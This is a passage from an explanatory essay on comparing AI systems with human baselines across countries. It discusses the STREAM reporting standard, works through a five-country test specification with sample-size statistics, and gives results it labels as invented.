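Comparing samples from several countries is the most direct test of whether local reference points matter, because it shows when they change the verdict. It costs far more than using a single sample, and someone must still choose the countries, the people within them and the languages.

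The statement that an AI system beat 70% of a country's sample on a set of tasks remains true even if the test's format is unfamiliar there, but the system may not reason better than 70% of people in that country.

### Saying who the people were

All of these comparisons require basic information that AI companies often leave out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though most of its questions would suit any evaluation. One problem it identifies is that companies may say a model scored "above human average" without defining the expertise of the people it was compared with.

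STREAM's checklist has three items on the human baseline. A report should describe the sample of people and how the evaluators recruited them. It should give statistics on their performance and explain any differences between their test and the AI's. And it should describe how the evaluators got people to perform, which would include things like time limits and incentives. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The report should also give measures of uncertainty and the number of times the AI took the test.

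A description of the sample has to include the number of participants and their qualifications. For example, a paper could replace "above the human average" with "above the median of 41 doctoral students in virology at three US universities, whom we recruited by email, paid $100 an hour and tested in English" (an invented sample). A reader in Brazil could see from the longer version that the study didn't test virologists there, though not how they would have done.

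The checklist has no specific items for participants' country, schooling or first language. Adding them would be easy, since evaluators usually know these things or can ask. Evaluators should also report whom they invited and how many refused, because people who agree to spend a day on difficult questions may be unusually good at them.

STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not of the evaluation, so a company could satisfy the standard by perfectly describing a badly chosen sample. McCaslin and colleagues also allow developers to withhold dangerous details from the public if they give them to an independent body. Developers would rarely need to withhold the nationality and training of the people in a human baseline.

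### Rewriting "matches a well-educated adult"

These ideas can turn a vague definition into a testable claim. The table gives one possible version, using five countries chosen for their different school systems and languages. It defines "well-educated" as having at least a bachelor's degree or the equivalent (level 6 in UNESCO's international classification of education).

| Left open by the phrase | Choice |
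|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 new tasks, 25 in each of eight areas such as reading, planning and learning a new skill, without questions about national facts |
| Languages | English, Hindi, Korean, Portuguese and Swahili. People choose between English and their country's other test language, and the AI takes every version |
| People | Random samples of 400 graduates aged 25 to 64 in each of Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and the US |
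| Conditions | Six hours over two days, web search but no AI help, and a bonus for accuracy. The AI gets the same instructions and web access, and a published spending limit |
| Level | A higher total score than the median graduate in each country |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for the share of graduates beaten, which must lie entirely above 50% |

The evaluators would then replace the vague phrase with a specific claim: "On these 200 tasks and under these conditions, the AI scores higher than the median graduate in each of the five countries, with 95% confidence in each." They would compare the AI with each person on the version that person took. They would also publish results for each of the eight areas, since a total score can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

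The evaluators would also check each translated task for differential item functioning, and report the verdict with and without any suspect tasks.

In a sample of 400 people, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/400), or about 2.5 percentage points when p is near one half. The AI would therefore have to beat about 55% of a sample for the 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above 50%. If it were truly better than 60% of graduates in every country, it would pass all five comparisons about 90% of the time. If it were truly better than only 55% of them, it would pass all five less than 4% of the time.

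These intervals account for the sampling of people but not of tasks. If the AI gets 70% of the tasks right, the standard error from having only 200 tasks is about 3.2 points on its score. If graduates' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, an error of that size could shift the AI's rank by as much as 11 percentile points near the median. A claim about graduate-level ability in general would need many more tasks. With 2,000 tasks, the possible shift would fall to about 3 percentile points.

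Someone also has to be able to change the specification. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a given definition of AGI, who profits from its verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise it. Here, the company that built the AI shouldn't mark the answers, and an independent body with members from all five countries could replace tasks that leak onto the web and publish its reasons.

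Suppose the evaluators carried out the test and got these invented results.

| Country | Graduates the AI beat | 95% interval | Above the median graduate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 66% | 61–71% | Yes |
| United States | 63% | 58–68% | Yes |
| Brazil | 60% | 55–65% | Yes |
| India | 58% | 53–63% | Yes |
| Kenya | 52% | 47–57% | Too close to call |

The claim as written would fail, but the evaluators could accurately report that the AI beat the median graduate in four countries and that the result in Kenya was inconclusive. Kenyan graduates might be a more highly selected group, or the AI might be worse in Swahili. Comparing the AI's scores on the English and Swahili versions would help show which.
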